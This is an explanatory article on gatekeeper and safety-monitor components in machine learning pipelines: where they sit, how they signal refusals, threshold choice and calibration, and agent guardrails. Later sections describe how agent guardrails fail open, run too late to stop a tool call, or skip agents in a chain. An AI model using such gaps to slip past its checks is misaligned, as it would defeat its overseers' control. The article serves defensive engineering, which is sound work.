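# Gatekeeper components for machine learning pipelines: where they sit, how they refuse a prediction, and what redundancy adds

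## What is a gatekeeper, and why would a machine learning pipeline need one?

A gatekeeper, or gate for short, is a software component that decides whether the rest of a system may use a machine learning model's prediction. A machine learning model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The model is usually one stage in a pipeline, where sensors or databases supply data, earlier stages clean it, the model makes a prediction, and later stages act on the result. The gate either accepts each prediction, which passes it on, or refuses it, which signals that later stages must not use it. Engineers add gates because even good models sometimes make wrong predictions, and these usually look just like right ones.

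### From a probability to an answer

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph of a pet, it returns a probability for each class, say 93% dog and 7% cat. Most software needs a single class instead. A photo album, for example, files each picture under one heading, so the programmer adds a threshold. If the probability of a dog is above 50%, the program writes "dog" and discards the probabilities.

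Staron (2024), in *Machine Learning Infrastructure and Best Practices for Software Engineers*, uses this example to explain how machine learning differs from ordinary programming; the passage is online as Packt's *Probability and software*. Staron writes that the conversion is often harmless but can cause errors when the probability is close to the threshold. A picture scored at 51% and one scored at 99% both get the label "dog". If the 51% is well calibrated, that label is wrong for about 49 of every 100 such pictures, and every later step in the pipeline treats all 100 alike.

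Close calls can be recognized by their scores, but other errors have high scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), explains why this happens with neural networks. The last step of such a classifier is usually softmax, which only rescales the raw scores so that they add up to 100%, and the results are often overconfident. Some inputs also have no right answer among the model's labels. The survey describes a model that learned to label street scenes from a dataset with no class for dogs. When a dog crosses the road, the model will label it as something else. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% might not catch that error.

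### The safety cage and the gatekeeper

In the chapter that Packt put online, Staron's first example of a remedy is the "safety cage" that engineers build around the image classifier in a car's safety system. The cage contains no machine learning and uses rules to check whether a prediction is plausible in its context. For example, the classifier might mistake a camera image for a traffic light on a highway. Without the cage, the car might suddenly stop for a signal that does not exist.

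Staron's gatekeeper generalises the cage. It adds a signal to the model's output that the prediction "cannot be trusted/used". It can come last in the pipeline, or run in parallel with the model and check the quality of the data. He says such gates are common in perception systems, where the model detects objects in single images and the gate checks that the same object appears consistently across a sequence of images.

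His account also gives the gatekeeper wider duties, such as changing an out-of-bounds result to a valid one, or disconnecting the model and adapting the pipeline to the software's other components. A gatekeeper in the narrow sense only accepts or refuses a result. Correcting a result is in a way riskier, since the system then runs on a number that the model never produced.

Staron addresses his advice to builders of safety-critical systems, then extends it to mission-critical and business-critical ones. A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure people or damage their surroundings, as with automatic braking in a car. It is business-critical if its failure can cost the owner serious money or halt the business, even if nobody gets hurt. For example, a bad prediction from a model that sets prices in an online shop could lead the shop to sell a warehouse of laptops at a tenth of their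 value before anyone noticed. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026), in *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers*, list financial loss alongside harm to people, infrastructure and the environment. The gate works the same way in both settings, but how readily it should refuse depends on how much damage an error does compared with having no answer.

The idea also applies to models that generate text or code. A later chapter of the handbook, Packt's *Developing safety cages to prevent models from breaking the entire system*, uses the example of a model that writes programs. The cage consists of existing tools, SonarQube or CodeSonar, that scan every generated program for security vulnerabilities.

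### A wrong answer and a missing one

The argument for a gate is that the rest of the system can deal with a missing answer more easily than a wrong one. The gate does not improve the model itself. In *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli (2023) describe this in terms from dependable systems engineering. A misclassification is a content failure, in which an output arrives but is wrong, while an omission is the absence of a usable output.

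The receiving software can detect an omission far more easily than a wrong label. A wrong label arrives in the same format, at the same time and in the same field as a right one. To recognise it, the software would need to have the right answer already, and then it would hardly need the model. An omission shows up as an empty field or a flag, which a line of code can test for, and the designer can decide in advance what happens next. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) describes a car whose classifier is uncertain about a road sign. The car can look up GPS data or alert the driver to take control, but it does neither if the classifier confidently misreads the sign.

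*KinyaMed* (2026) describes a system for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, that works with text in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. When no model is running, or the model cannot classify a case or takes too long, the software returns an error that tells staff to triage the patient by hand. It writes no symptom report, urgency rating or queue position to the records. An earlier version fell back on simple keyword matching. In a test, the keyword matcher caught only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of the rest to the routine queue with a confident message. The developers removed it on the grounds that "nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged". They no longer have the script that produced the exact rates, so they report only the direction of the result, and no model had yet passed their own acceptance test. The example therefore illustrates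 the reasoning well but is weak evidence of how much a refusal helps.

Zoppi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to build a classifier that makes no mistakes, because the space of possible inputs is too large and classifiers behave unpredictably on inputs near the boundary between two classes. Khokhar and colleagues go further in their 2026 article and call the pursuit of a correct classifier a waste of time and resources. That seems too strong, since a pipeline can have both an accurate model and a gate, and a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for the gate to catch. But as long as some errors remain, the pipeline needs a way to handle them.

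Omissions also have drawbacks. A component that always refuses is never wrong, but it is useless, as the *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* article points out. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) studied a drone that has lost track of its position and must pick an emergency landing site from a camera image. If the gate refuses every candidate site, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Refusing a good site can therefore leave the drone, and the people under it, worse off. A missing answer is easier to handle only if the system has a tolerable fallback.

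### Counting what a gate does

A model's prediction is either right or wrong, and the gate either accepts or refuses it. Zoppi and colleagues lay out the four possible outcomes for a gated classifier in a table. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 50 of them wrong, and the gate refuses 40 of the wrong ones and 60 of the right ones.

| | Gate accepts | Gate refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
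| **Model right** | 890 | 60 | 950 |
| **Model wrong** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Guerin and colleagues introduced three measures that, for a classifier, come straight out of these cells:

- *Safety gain* is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the gate refuses. Here it is 40 out of 1,000, or 4%.
- *Residual hazard* is the share of all inputs on which the model is wrong and the gate accepts: 10 out of 1,000, or 1%.
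- *Availability cost* is the share of all inputs on which the model is right and the gate refuses: 60 out of 1,000, or 6%.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's own error rate, here 5%, because the gate can only move errors from one to the other.

The residual hazard of 1% is a share of all 1,000 inputs, but the later stages of the pipeline receive only the 900 accepted predictions. Of these, 10 are wrong, or about 1.1%, and 890 are correct, or 98.9%. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, call the second percentage nonrejected accuracy. It is higher than the 95% accuracy before the gate, but the share of all inputs that get a correct answer falls from 95% to 89%. Readers need both figures to judge the gate's effect.

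Research papers often report results as rates within a row of the table. The gate's recall, the fraction of errors it catches, is the safety gain divided by the model's error rate, or 40 of 50 (80%). Its false-positive rate is the availability cost divided by the share of right predictions, or 60 of 950 (6.3%). Because right predictions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1 in this example, even that low false-positive rate means that 60 of the gate's 100 refusals hit correct predictions.

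No single measure is enough to judge a gate, as some deliberately silly gates on the same 1,000 predictions show:

| Gate | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0% | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Refuses 100 at random (on average) | 0.5% | 4.5% | 9.5% | 5% |
| The gate in the example | 4% | 1% | 6% | 1.1% |
| Refuses everything | 5% | 0% | 95% | none accepted |

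The gate that refuses everything has the best possible safety gain and residual hazard. The random gate lowers the residual hazard a little, but only by discarding predictions, and the predictions it lets through are as unreliable as before.

In this simple form, the measures treat all errors as equal. Guerin and colleagues regard this as the scheme's main weakness, because reading a 30 speed limit as a 20 is a smaller mistake than reading a stop sign as a 30 limit. Their general definitions can account for this by scoring how safe the future is expected to be after each prediction, then comparing the scores with and without the gate. If a wrong prediction that gets through scores 0 and every other outcome scores 1, the average difference is exactly the share of inputs in the "wrong and refused" cell. With finer scores, the safety gain can be negative, as it is when the drone's gate refuses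 good landing sites.

Someone also has to decide what counts as wrong. This is obvious for a classifier, but a model that draws boxes around objects can be partly right. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied runway detection in images from a landing aircraft. They counted a whole image as wrong if the model missed a runway or reported one that was not there. A predicted box matched the true one only if their overlap was at least 70% of the total area they covered, a stricter limit than the usual 50%. A looser limit would have counted some of the model's errors as successes, changing all three measures without any change to the gate. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) also uses these measures to compare monitors for automated driving.

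### Other names, and other gatekeepers

Gatekeepers go by many names, partly because separate research communities developed them without much contact. Engineers of dependable systems mostly say safety monitor or runtime monitor, and Ferreira and colleagues also found safety kernel, safety manager, safety bag and emergency layer. Zoppi and colleagues write safety wrapper, and supervisor is also common. The title of *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* is a name for the classifier and its protective components together. Machine learning researchers speak of a reject option, classification with rejection or selective classification, meaning that a classifier may answer "no prediction" instead of naming a class. In many of those designs, the model learns to refuse as part of its own training, so there is no separate component.

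Two unrelated things are also called gatekeepers. In cloud computing, Microsoft documents a gatekeeper pattern in which a dedicated host checks and cleans client requests before they reach an application, to protect it from attackers. *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), from the British research funder ARIA, used the word for an AI system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits. ARIA has since changed this plan. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before and turns to tools for mathematically verifying software and other systems, starting with cybersecurity.

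## Where can a gatekeeper sit, and how does it signal a refusal?

A gate can run before the model, beside it, or after it. Its position determines what information it has, how long the pipeline waits, and what happens if the gate fails. Khokhar and colleagues describe five ways to build a gate around a single classifier, adapted from older designs for critical systems. An input processor runs before the classifier, an output processor runs after it, and a watchdog timer runs beside it. A safety wrapper can do all of these jobs, and a self-checking classifier has the check built in.

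Suppose that a model needs 40 milliseconds (ms) for a prediction and a gate needs 15 ms for a verdict:

| Position of the gate | Wait for an accepted prediction | Wait for a refusal | If the gate stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 55 ms | 15 ms | The model gets no input |
| Beside the model | 40 ms | 15 ms | Depends on how the two paths join |
| After the model | 55 ms | 55 ms | Predictions never leave the gate |

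The middle row assumes that the computer can run both at full speed at the same time.

### Before the model

An input processor examines the data and decides whether the classifier should receive it. It might look for noise in an image, sensor values outside their usual range, or out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the model's training data. If it refuses an input, the classifier doesn't run, which saves time and computing power.

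The drawback is that the gate has to decide before the model makes a prediction. It can't catch an error on an input that looks normal, such as a sharp, well-lit photograph of a dog that the model classifies as a cat. It also can't determine whether the model would have classified a flawed input correctly. Khokhar and colleagues note that some classifiers handle minor corruption well, so a gate that refuses every slightly blurred image prevents many correct predictions. The gate should refuse only images too damaged for its particular classifier, so engineers may have to retune it whenever they replace the model.

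Some input processors also repair the data. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. A large difference between the two images suggests that something is wrong with the original. The rebuilt image often has less noise, so the pipeline can pass it to the classifier instead of refusing. This might yield some usable predictions, but the autoencoder could also remove a detail that the classifier needs.

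If this gate crashes, no input reaches the model, so every input ends in an omission. Bypassing the gate would restore the predictions, but they would be unchecked.

### After the model

An output processor uses the classifier's probabilities and can refuse a prediction when the highest probability is too low or the entropy is too high. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. With two classes, a 50/50 split has the highest possible entropy and a 99/1 split has very little. Khokhar and colleagues call this the simplest of their designs. It catches errors when the top probabilities are close but misses confident errors, and its results depend heavily on the threshold.

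A gate in this position can compare the model's prediction with a map, earlier predictions or the original input, without having to rely on probabilities. The safety cage that rejects a traffic light on a highway works this way, so it can act only after the model has reported the light.

Staron's diagram on Packt's site puts the gate last so that the result is always binary. Later stages then don't have to interpret a probability or choose their own thresholds. Putting the gate last also means that no prediction can bypass it, provided the only route from the model to the rest of the system runs through the gate. The drawback is that even a refusal takes the full running time of the model and the gate.

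### Inside the model, or all around it

A self-checking classifier produces a trust score along with its prediction. For example, a classifier that turns a raw score into a yes or no can also report how far the score was from the dividing line. This adds little work, but common machine learning libraries such as scikit-learn, PyTorch and Keras don't supply such scores by default, according to Khokhar and colleagues. The trust score also relies on the same learned features as the prediction. If the model has learned to recognise boats by the water around them, its trust score may be high for any object surrounded by water.

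A safety wrapper can gather evidence before, during and after the prediction. If the engineers have no access to the model's internals, the wrapper can still check inputs and outputs, ask the model for extra predictions, or run a second classifier and see whether the two agree. If they do have access, it can read which neurons are active, or the length of the input's path through a decision tree, while the model is running, so the delay is small. But a wrapper that reads the internals is complex to design and takes a lot of work to tune, and it may work poorly after even a slight change in the system's behaviour.

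Khokhar and colleagues tested three of the designs on the same logistic regression classifier, using records of a control system with air and oil leaks and of computer networks under attack. Some types of fault and attack appeared only in the test data, to imitate unexpected inputs in service. The input processor was a small classifier that sorted inputs into known and unknown. The output processor used a probability threshold meant to refuse roughly 15% of predictions, and the wrapper refused a prediction if either check did.

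| Gate | Leaks: wrong and accepted | Leaks: refused | Networks: wrong and accepted | Networks: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Before (input processor) | 2.5% | 18.3% | 19.1% | 23.2% |
| After (output processor) | 4.4% | 21.0% | 18.8% | 11.3% |
| Both (safety wrapper) | 0.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 34.5% |

The better single position depended on the dataset. On the leak data, the input processor left fewer errors and refused less often than the output processor. On the network data, the output processor did slightly better, with half as many refusals.

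In the network results, the two checks hardly ever refused the same input. The wrapper refused 34.5% of inputs, almost exactly the sum of what the two checks refused separately. The errors they caught add up in the same way, which is a good argument for checking in both places, although the refusals of correct predictions add up too.

The input processor may perform worse in practice than it did here. It was a supervised classifier, so it had to be trained on labelled examples of "unknown" data, which a team preparing for unexpected inputs may not have.

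### Beside the model

A watchdog timer measures how long the classifier takes. If the answer comes too early, the timer raises an alert and the system discards the prediction. If it comes too late, the next stage has already proceeded without it. The timer adds almost no delay and works with any classifier. It can reveal a computer that is performing poorly, a malicious program slowing it down, or an unusual path through the model. But most wrong predictions probably take a normal amount of time, so the timer misses them. Engineers must also reset the limits when they change the hardware. Khokhar and colleagues left the timer out of their experiments because the results could differ greatly on another machine.

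Staron's parallel data check uses the same information as an input processor and misses the same errors, but the model doesn't have to wait for it. Whenever the gate refuses, some of the model's computation is wasted.

Unlike a gate in the other positions, a parallel gate can't stop a prediction by itself, because the prediction travels to the next stage on a separate path. The two paths have to meet at a joining point, which is software that holds the prediction until the gate's verdict arrives and then releases or discards it. Without a joining point, the gate only logs predictions that the system should not have used.

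Even with a joining point, a verdict can arrive late or get attached to the wrong input. For example, a camera might take 30 pictures a second, or one every 33 ms. The model needs 30 ms per picture, and the gate needs 70 ms but can work on several pictures at once. Sunlight blinds the camera in picture 3 only. The model's prediction for picture 3 is ready 97 ms after the camera took picture 1, when the only verdict available is the one for picture 1. If the joining point uses the latest verdict, it releases the bad prediction. The refusal of picture 3 arrives 40 ms later, and the joining point applies it to picture 5, discarding a good prediction even though all the gate's verdicts were correct.

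The usual remedy is to number each picture and attach that number to both its prediction and its verdict. The joining point then waits for the verdict with the matching number. This prevents the mix-up but removes much of the speed advantage, since every prediction waits for the slower path. The designer also has to set a deadline and treat a late verdict as a refusal. A short deadline discards good predictions whenever the gate is slow, while a long one may leave the system too little time to react.

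The joining point also determines what happens when the gate crashes. In a fail-closed design, it releases a prediction only after an explicit "accept", so a crash stops the flow of predictions. In a fail-open design, it releases everything the gate doesn't refuse, so after a crash every prediction goes through, possibly without anyone noticing.

### How the next stage learns of a refusal

One way to signal a refusal is to send nothing. This works if the next stage expects a message at fixed intervals and reacts when one is missing. In the railway systems that Khokhar and colleagues give as an example, components exchange messages in regular cycles, and the system considers a component faulty if it stays silent for many cycles. In other systems, silence already has a meaning. An obstacle detector might send a message only when it finds an obstacle. If a gate deletes a doubtful detection to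 refuse it, the braking software receives nothing, just as it would on an empty road. The same problem arises with a detector that sends a list of obstacles every cycle, because an empty list is a valid answer.

The gate can instead pass the prediction on with a validity flag, which is the extra signal in Staron's diagram. Engineers can then study refused predictions, and a low-stakes use, such as a monthly statistic, can accept predictions that are not reliable enough for braking. However, the label is still in its usual place, so a program written before the gate existed will read it and skip the flag. Nothing crashes, so the mistake can go unnoticed until a refused prediction causes damage.

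A gatekeeper can return a reserved value such as "no decision" in place of the label, so the next stage can't use a wrong label by accident. However, a poorly chosen value can be mistaken for a real label. If a programmer uses −1 for "no decision" and a Python program uses that value to look up a class name in a list, it gets the last name, because index −1 refers to the last item in Python. A similar error can occur with missing measurements. Many programs mark a missing number as NaN ("not a number"), and any test of whether NaN is smaller than another number comes out false, so a rule that brakes when the distance is below 10 metres will not brake when the distance is missing.

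The gate can substitute a safe value for a doubtful prediction, such as "red" for an unreadable traffic light, so later stages need no changes. But a value that is cautious in one place can be dangerous in another. A speed limit of 30 km/h is reasonable in a town but hazardous on a motorway with traffic close behind. Substitution also hides the refusal, so unless the gate keeps a log, nobody can tell afterwards how many "red" outputs came from the model and how many from the gate.

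Software can also raise an exception, an error that stops the program unless the programmer has written code to handle it. This is harder to overlook than a flag. Some services mix these conventions. Microsoft's content filter for language models returns an error if it refuses the user's prompt, but if it filters the model's answer, the response arrives with a "finish reason" field set to "content_filter". A program that checks only for errors could treat a cut-off answer as complete.

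In a safety function, the gatekeeper should probably remove the label and send an explicit refusal on every cycle. The next stage then has no wrong label to use, and it can distinguish a refusal from an empty road or a broken cable.

### Guardrails in agent software

The same choices appear in software for AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through tools, such as searching files or cancelling orders. The *Guardrails* page of OpenAI's documentation for its Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, describes checks on the user's input, the agent's final output and individual tool calls. An input or output guardrail returns a result with a true-or-false field called a tripwire. If it is true, the software raises an exception and halts the run.

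By default, an input guardrail runs in parallel with the agent. This keeps the delay short, but the documentation warns that the model may already have used tools by the time the guardrail triggers. An agent could, for instance, cancel an order before the guardrail raises an exception, which can then block only the final answer. Developers can change one setting to make the guardrail finish before the model starts. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's current guide, advises this when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky, and suggests the parallel setting when speed matters more.

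When several agents work in a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent, and output guardrails run only for the agent that gives the final answer. An agent in the middle may call tools without either check, so the current guide recommends putting a check next to the tool whose action has consequences. For cybersecurity work, it also recommends that sensitive actions be reviewed before they run and that the system fail closed if the review times out.

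A true-or-false signal is simple, but the code that sets it and the code that reads it must agree on what "true" means. The two OpenAI pages each give a sample guardrail meant to stop users from getting help with math homework. In the current guide, the tripwire becomes true if the request is homework. In the input example on the older SDK page, it becomes true if the request is *not* homework, although the rest of the sample is written for a homework question to trigger it. A gate copied from that version would refuse ordinary customers and accept homework requests. The same mistake is easy to make in a real product, and a test with one request of each kind would reveal it.

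A separate OpenAI library, also called Guardrails, has a more serious flaw. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail fails to run, perhaps because of a mistyped model name, the library by default reports the tripwire as false and continues. The application gets the same signal from a broken guardrail as from one that found no problem. OpenAI calls this setting "fail-safe", though it is fail-open in the sense above. A stricter setting raises an exception instead. OpenAI's *Tripwires* adds that developers can suppress the exception for an actual violation and handle the violation themselves. The hard stop then becomes a flag that the developer has to remember to check.

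Chatbots that show their answers word by word face a similar timing problem. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that holds back each piece of text until it has been checked, which slows the response. Microsoft also offers a mode without this delay, but the filter's decisions can lag behind the text by up to about 1,000 characters. A reader may therefore see a long paragraph before the filter refuses it, and the software can then only hide it.

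### Verdicts that never reach the output

A gate can give good verdicts on time and still have no effect because of how later stages treat them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, found this in a gateway from their own research group that checks requests before an AI agent's tools carry them out. Its earlier stages settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a neural classifier. The gateway blocks any request that remains unresolved at the end.

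In a test with 25,000 requests, 7,453 went to the classifier. It judged 1,342 of them harmless, but later rules blocked all but 12 of these. The researchers then replaced the classifier's verdict with a constant, first always "harmful" and then always "harmless", changing nothing else. The two versions of the gateway disagreed on only 152 requests, or 0.6% of the total, so no classifier in that position could have changed more outcomes. Installing a much stronger classifier changed only 16 decisions.

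The more common test is to switch a stage off and see what gets worse. Here, that test overstated the classifier's importance. Switching off the classifier changed 674 decisions, but mostly because of how the gateway handles requests when that stage is missing, rather than because of the classifier's own verdicts.

The same paper describes an even simpler case in SafeHarness, a system from another group. A language model checks only inputs that already match a fixed pattern, and the system flags an input if the pattern matches *or* the language model rejects it. Every input that reaches the language model is therefore already flagged, whatever the model's verdict. The language model has no effect as a gate, though it does still rewrite the text that the agent receives.

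Tests of the gate's own accuracy can't reveal this kind of fault, because nothing is wrong with the gate. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş showed this in a simulation built from publicly available classifiers. In 42 different set-ups, they changed the final rules so that a "harmless" verdict could no longer release anything. Monitoring the classifier's accuracy never detected the fault, checking for a significant drop in the whole system's performance detected it in 20 set-ups, and the constant-verdict test detected it in all 42. The constant-verdict test needs little more than two runs of the pipeline on the same data, so it is an easy way to find out whether a gate is connected to anything.

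## How does a gatekeeper at the end turn an uncertain score into a yes or a no?

A gate at the end of a pipeline compares the model's score with a threshold. If the score is a probability, engineers can calculate the best threshold from how harmful each kind of mistake would be. The common choice of 50% is best only if a wrong "yes" is as harmful as a wrong "no", which is rarely true in a safety function.

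### A threshold from two costs

Suppose a camera watches a railway crossing, and a model estimates the probability *p* that something is blocking the track. A "yes" stops the next train and a "no" lets it through. On an arbitrary scale, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, a missed obstacle as a loss of 99, and a correct answer as 0.

A "yes" is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. A "no" is wrong with probability *p*, so its expected cost is 99 × *p*. "Yes" is the cheaper answer when

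1 − *p* < 99 × *p*, which means *p* > 0.01.

In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, here 1/100.

Most alarms just above such a low threshold are false. Of 1,000 images with a 2% probability of an obstacle, about 20 show one, and the gate stops the train for all 1,000. That produces about 980 false alarms, but letting every train through would be worse, because each missed obstacle counts as much as 99 false alarms and 20 of them count as much as 1,980.

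### Adding a refusal

In 1970 C. K. Chow analysed a recogniser that can also refuse to answer, with a fixed loss for each refusal. At the crossing, a refusal might mean that a signaller looks at the picture, with a loss of 0.3. The gate then picks whichever of "yes", "no" and refusal has the lowest expected loss. This is "no" when 99 × *p* < 0.3, or *p* below about 0.003, and "yes" when 1 − *p* < 0.3, or *p* above 0.7. Between these thresholds, the gate refuses.

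| Probability of an obstacle | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" | Cost of refusing | Best of two answers | Best with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.3 | No | No |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.3 | No | Refuse |
| 20% | 0.8 | 19.8 | 0.3 | Yes | Refuse |
| 90% | 0.1 | 89.1 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |

The threshold for "yes" rises from 1% to 70%, because the gate no longer has to stop a train for every slight doubt. The signaller handles those cases instead.

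The gate should refuse only when refusing has a lower expected loss than either answer. At *p* = 0.01, where the choice between the two answers is hardest, both have an expected loss of 0.99, so if a refusal's loss is greater than that, the gate should never refuse. If a refusal's loss is only 0.05, the gate should answer "no" below about 0.0005, answer "yes" above 0.95, and refuse in between. That loss depends on what the system does after a refusal, so engineers need to know this before they can set the thresholds.

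Chow's rule is simpler if all errors carry the same penalty. With a penalty of 1 for an error and 0.3 for a refusal, the gate accepts the most likely class if its probability is at least 70%. Many gates use a single threshold like this, but it would be dangerous at the crossing because the gate would accept a "no" with a 25% chance of an obstacle, at an expected penalty of almost 25.

### When the next component takes only "yes" or "no"

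If the next component has no way to receive a refusal, the gate has to turn each one into an answer. Suppose that of 1,000 images, 900 have a 0.1% probability of an obstacle, 60 have 0.5%, 30 have 20%, and 10 have 90%. The expected total cost depends on what the gate does with the 90 doubtful images in the middle:

| Policy | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Refuse the doubtful images | 117 |
| Use the two-answer threshold of 1% | 144 |
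| Turn every refusal into "yes" | 174 |
| Turn every refusal into "no" | 714 |

Turning every refusal into "yes" is worse than having no refusals, because it stops the train for the 60 images that are almost certainly clear. If the interface allows only two answers, the gate should use the 1% threshold.

Like any substitute value, a fixed answer for uncertain scores is safe only if it is safe in every situation where the score might be uncertain. Stopping a train is usually safe, but a train with a fire on board shouldn't stop in a tunnel.

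Staron's always-binary result can preserve the refusal if it is a validity flag sent along with the label, because the next component can then still distinguish all three cases. The refusal is lost when the yes or no is itself the answer.

### Probabilities that mean what they say

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 images a 0.2% probability of showing an obstacle, and the gate answers "no" to all of them. With calibrated probabilities, about 2 of those answers would be misses. If 20 of the images actually show an obstacle, the average loss per "no" is 1.98, more than six times the loss from a refusal.

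Low thresholds make this hard to check. To be 95% confident that the real rate of obstacles is below 0.3%, testers need about 1,000 labelled images from that score range with no obstacles in them. If one image does contain an obstacle, they need about 1,600 in total.

A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before softmax turns them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. For example, a temperature of 2 turns a 99/1 split into about 91/9. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of labelled examples. In a two-class problem, scaling doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so it can't help the gate separate right predictions from wrong ones. It only brings the model's confidence closer to its actual chance of being right, which Chow's rule assumes when it sets the threshold.

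Scaling also can't fix overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a simple classifier separates cats from dogs by weight, with a raw score that is zero at 7 kilograms and rises by 1 with each extra kilogram. It gives a 9-kilogram animal an 88% probability of being a dog, which may be reasonable, but it gives a 400-kilogram horse a probability so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to 1. Many neural networks behave similarly, because their raw scores keep growing linearly as inputs move away from the training data. Zoppi and colleagues cite this finding as a reason not to rely on a classifier's confidence alone.

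*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) explains when that confidence is useful. A classifier is typically least confident near its decision boundary, the line where it switches from one class to another. If many training examples lie near the boundary, the classes overlap there, and low confidence is a sensible reason to refuse. If few or none do, the boundary's position depends on assumptions built into the model, so an input's distance from it means little. Varshney recommends that a person always examine inputs with rare combinations of features.

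Khokhar and colleagues encountered this problem with a gate that refused any prediction below 80% confidence. One classifier, a random forest, was almost always more confident than the threshold, so the gate had almost no effect. Given only inputs meant to be unfamiliar, it refused none on two datasets and 4% on a third, while gates that examined the inputs refused between 82% and 100%. With an image classifier, the confidence gate refused 90% of the unfamiliar inputs on a dataset of facial expressions, but only 32% on flowers and 26% on food. The researchers generated the unfamiliar inputs artificially, so the rates may differ for real ones.

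### How much to accept

If the confidence threshold is raised, the gate accepts fewer predictions. If the scores are informative, the error rate among those it accepts also falls. Selective classification is the study of this trade-off. Its two main quantities are coverage, the share of predictions the gate accepts, and selective risk, the error rate among those it accepts.

The average risk can hide poor predictions near the threshold. If a calibrated model has a threshold of 70%, predictions just above it are wrong about 30% of the time, even if the risk over all accepted predictions is only 3%. Raising the threshold slightly would reject about three wrong predictions for every seven right ones. Whether that is worthwhile again depends on how bad an error is compared with a refusal.

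Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured the trade-off for automated decision gates, where a program has a model choose from a list of options and acts on the choice without human review. They compared trained classifiers, general language models and "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing any text. One task was to match a user's request to one of 150 intents, such as those a virtual assistant handles. Another was to make workflow decisions about invoices, customer service, security incidents and the records of AI agents.

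The table shows three of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers across ten groups of predictions, sorted by confidence. The last column shows the largest share of predictions that a gate could accept with at most 5% errors if the engineer chose the threshold with hindsight.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accepted at 5% risk |
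|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, intents | 91.3% | 0.032 | 93% |
| Jev, workflows | 73.2% | 0.033 | 13% |
| Kev-9B, intents | 85.0% | 0.377 | 61% |
| Kev-9B, workflows | 71.2% | 0.087 | 12% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, intents | 91.2% | 0.044 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, workflows | 73.3% | 0.061 | 42% |

Neither accuracy nor calibration alone can predict how useful a gate will be. Jev, a commercial decision model, is about equally well calibrated on the intent and workflow tasks, yet the gate can accept seven times as many of its intent predictions. A calibrated model can still give low confidence scores most of the time, so that few of its predictions reach a high threshold. On workflows, Qwen3.6-27B has the same accuracy as Jev and a slightly worse calibration error, but the gate can accept three times as many of its predictions. Its errors must be more heavily concentrated among its less confident answers than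 Jev's are.

When Rafe and Das chose the thresholds on separate data, as an engineer would have to, the gate accepted 93% of Jev's intent predictions, with an error rate of 4.9%. It accepted 17% of the workflow predictions, with an error rate of 5.8%, which missed the target.

The workflow results need some caution because the reference answers came from another language model, whose own answers agreed with each other only 73.5% of the time on the same kind of question. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable decisions that differ from that model's answers. This could explain part of the gap between the two tasks, though it doesn't easily explain why Qwen and Jev differ so much on the same questions.

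### What moves a threshold

A threshold that works for one task can fail when the list of options changes. Kev-9B comes with a fixed temperature of 2.3, which its developers fitted on questions with few options. With 150 intents to choose from, that temperature raised its calibration error from 0.051 to 0.377.

For example, suppose a model gives its top option 90% before scaling. If there is only one other option, a temperature of 2.3 lowers the 90% to about 72%. If 149 other options share the remaining 10% equally, the same temperature lowers it to about 13%. Scaling raises each unlikely option only a little, but the increases add up across 149 options. A gate with a 50% threshold would accept the prediction in the first case and refuse it in the second.

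The names of the options can change a model's answer. When Rafe and Das swapped the words "yes" and "no" in the workflow questions but left each option's description unchanged, about half of Jev's answers flipped. With digits or random strings as names, fewer than 3% changed. A gate that asks such a model for a yes or a no should probably use neutral names and translate them into yes or no afterwards.

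Other models put nearly all their probability on one option, so their top scores are nearly all the same and a threshold can't do much with them. When the researchers read Gemma-4-31B's probabilities directly, it gave its top option at least 99.9% in 78% of the workflow decisions. Its accuracy was only 74%, so at least 3% of all its decisions were wrong despite a score of 99.9% or more.

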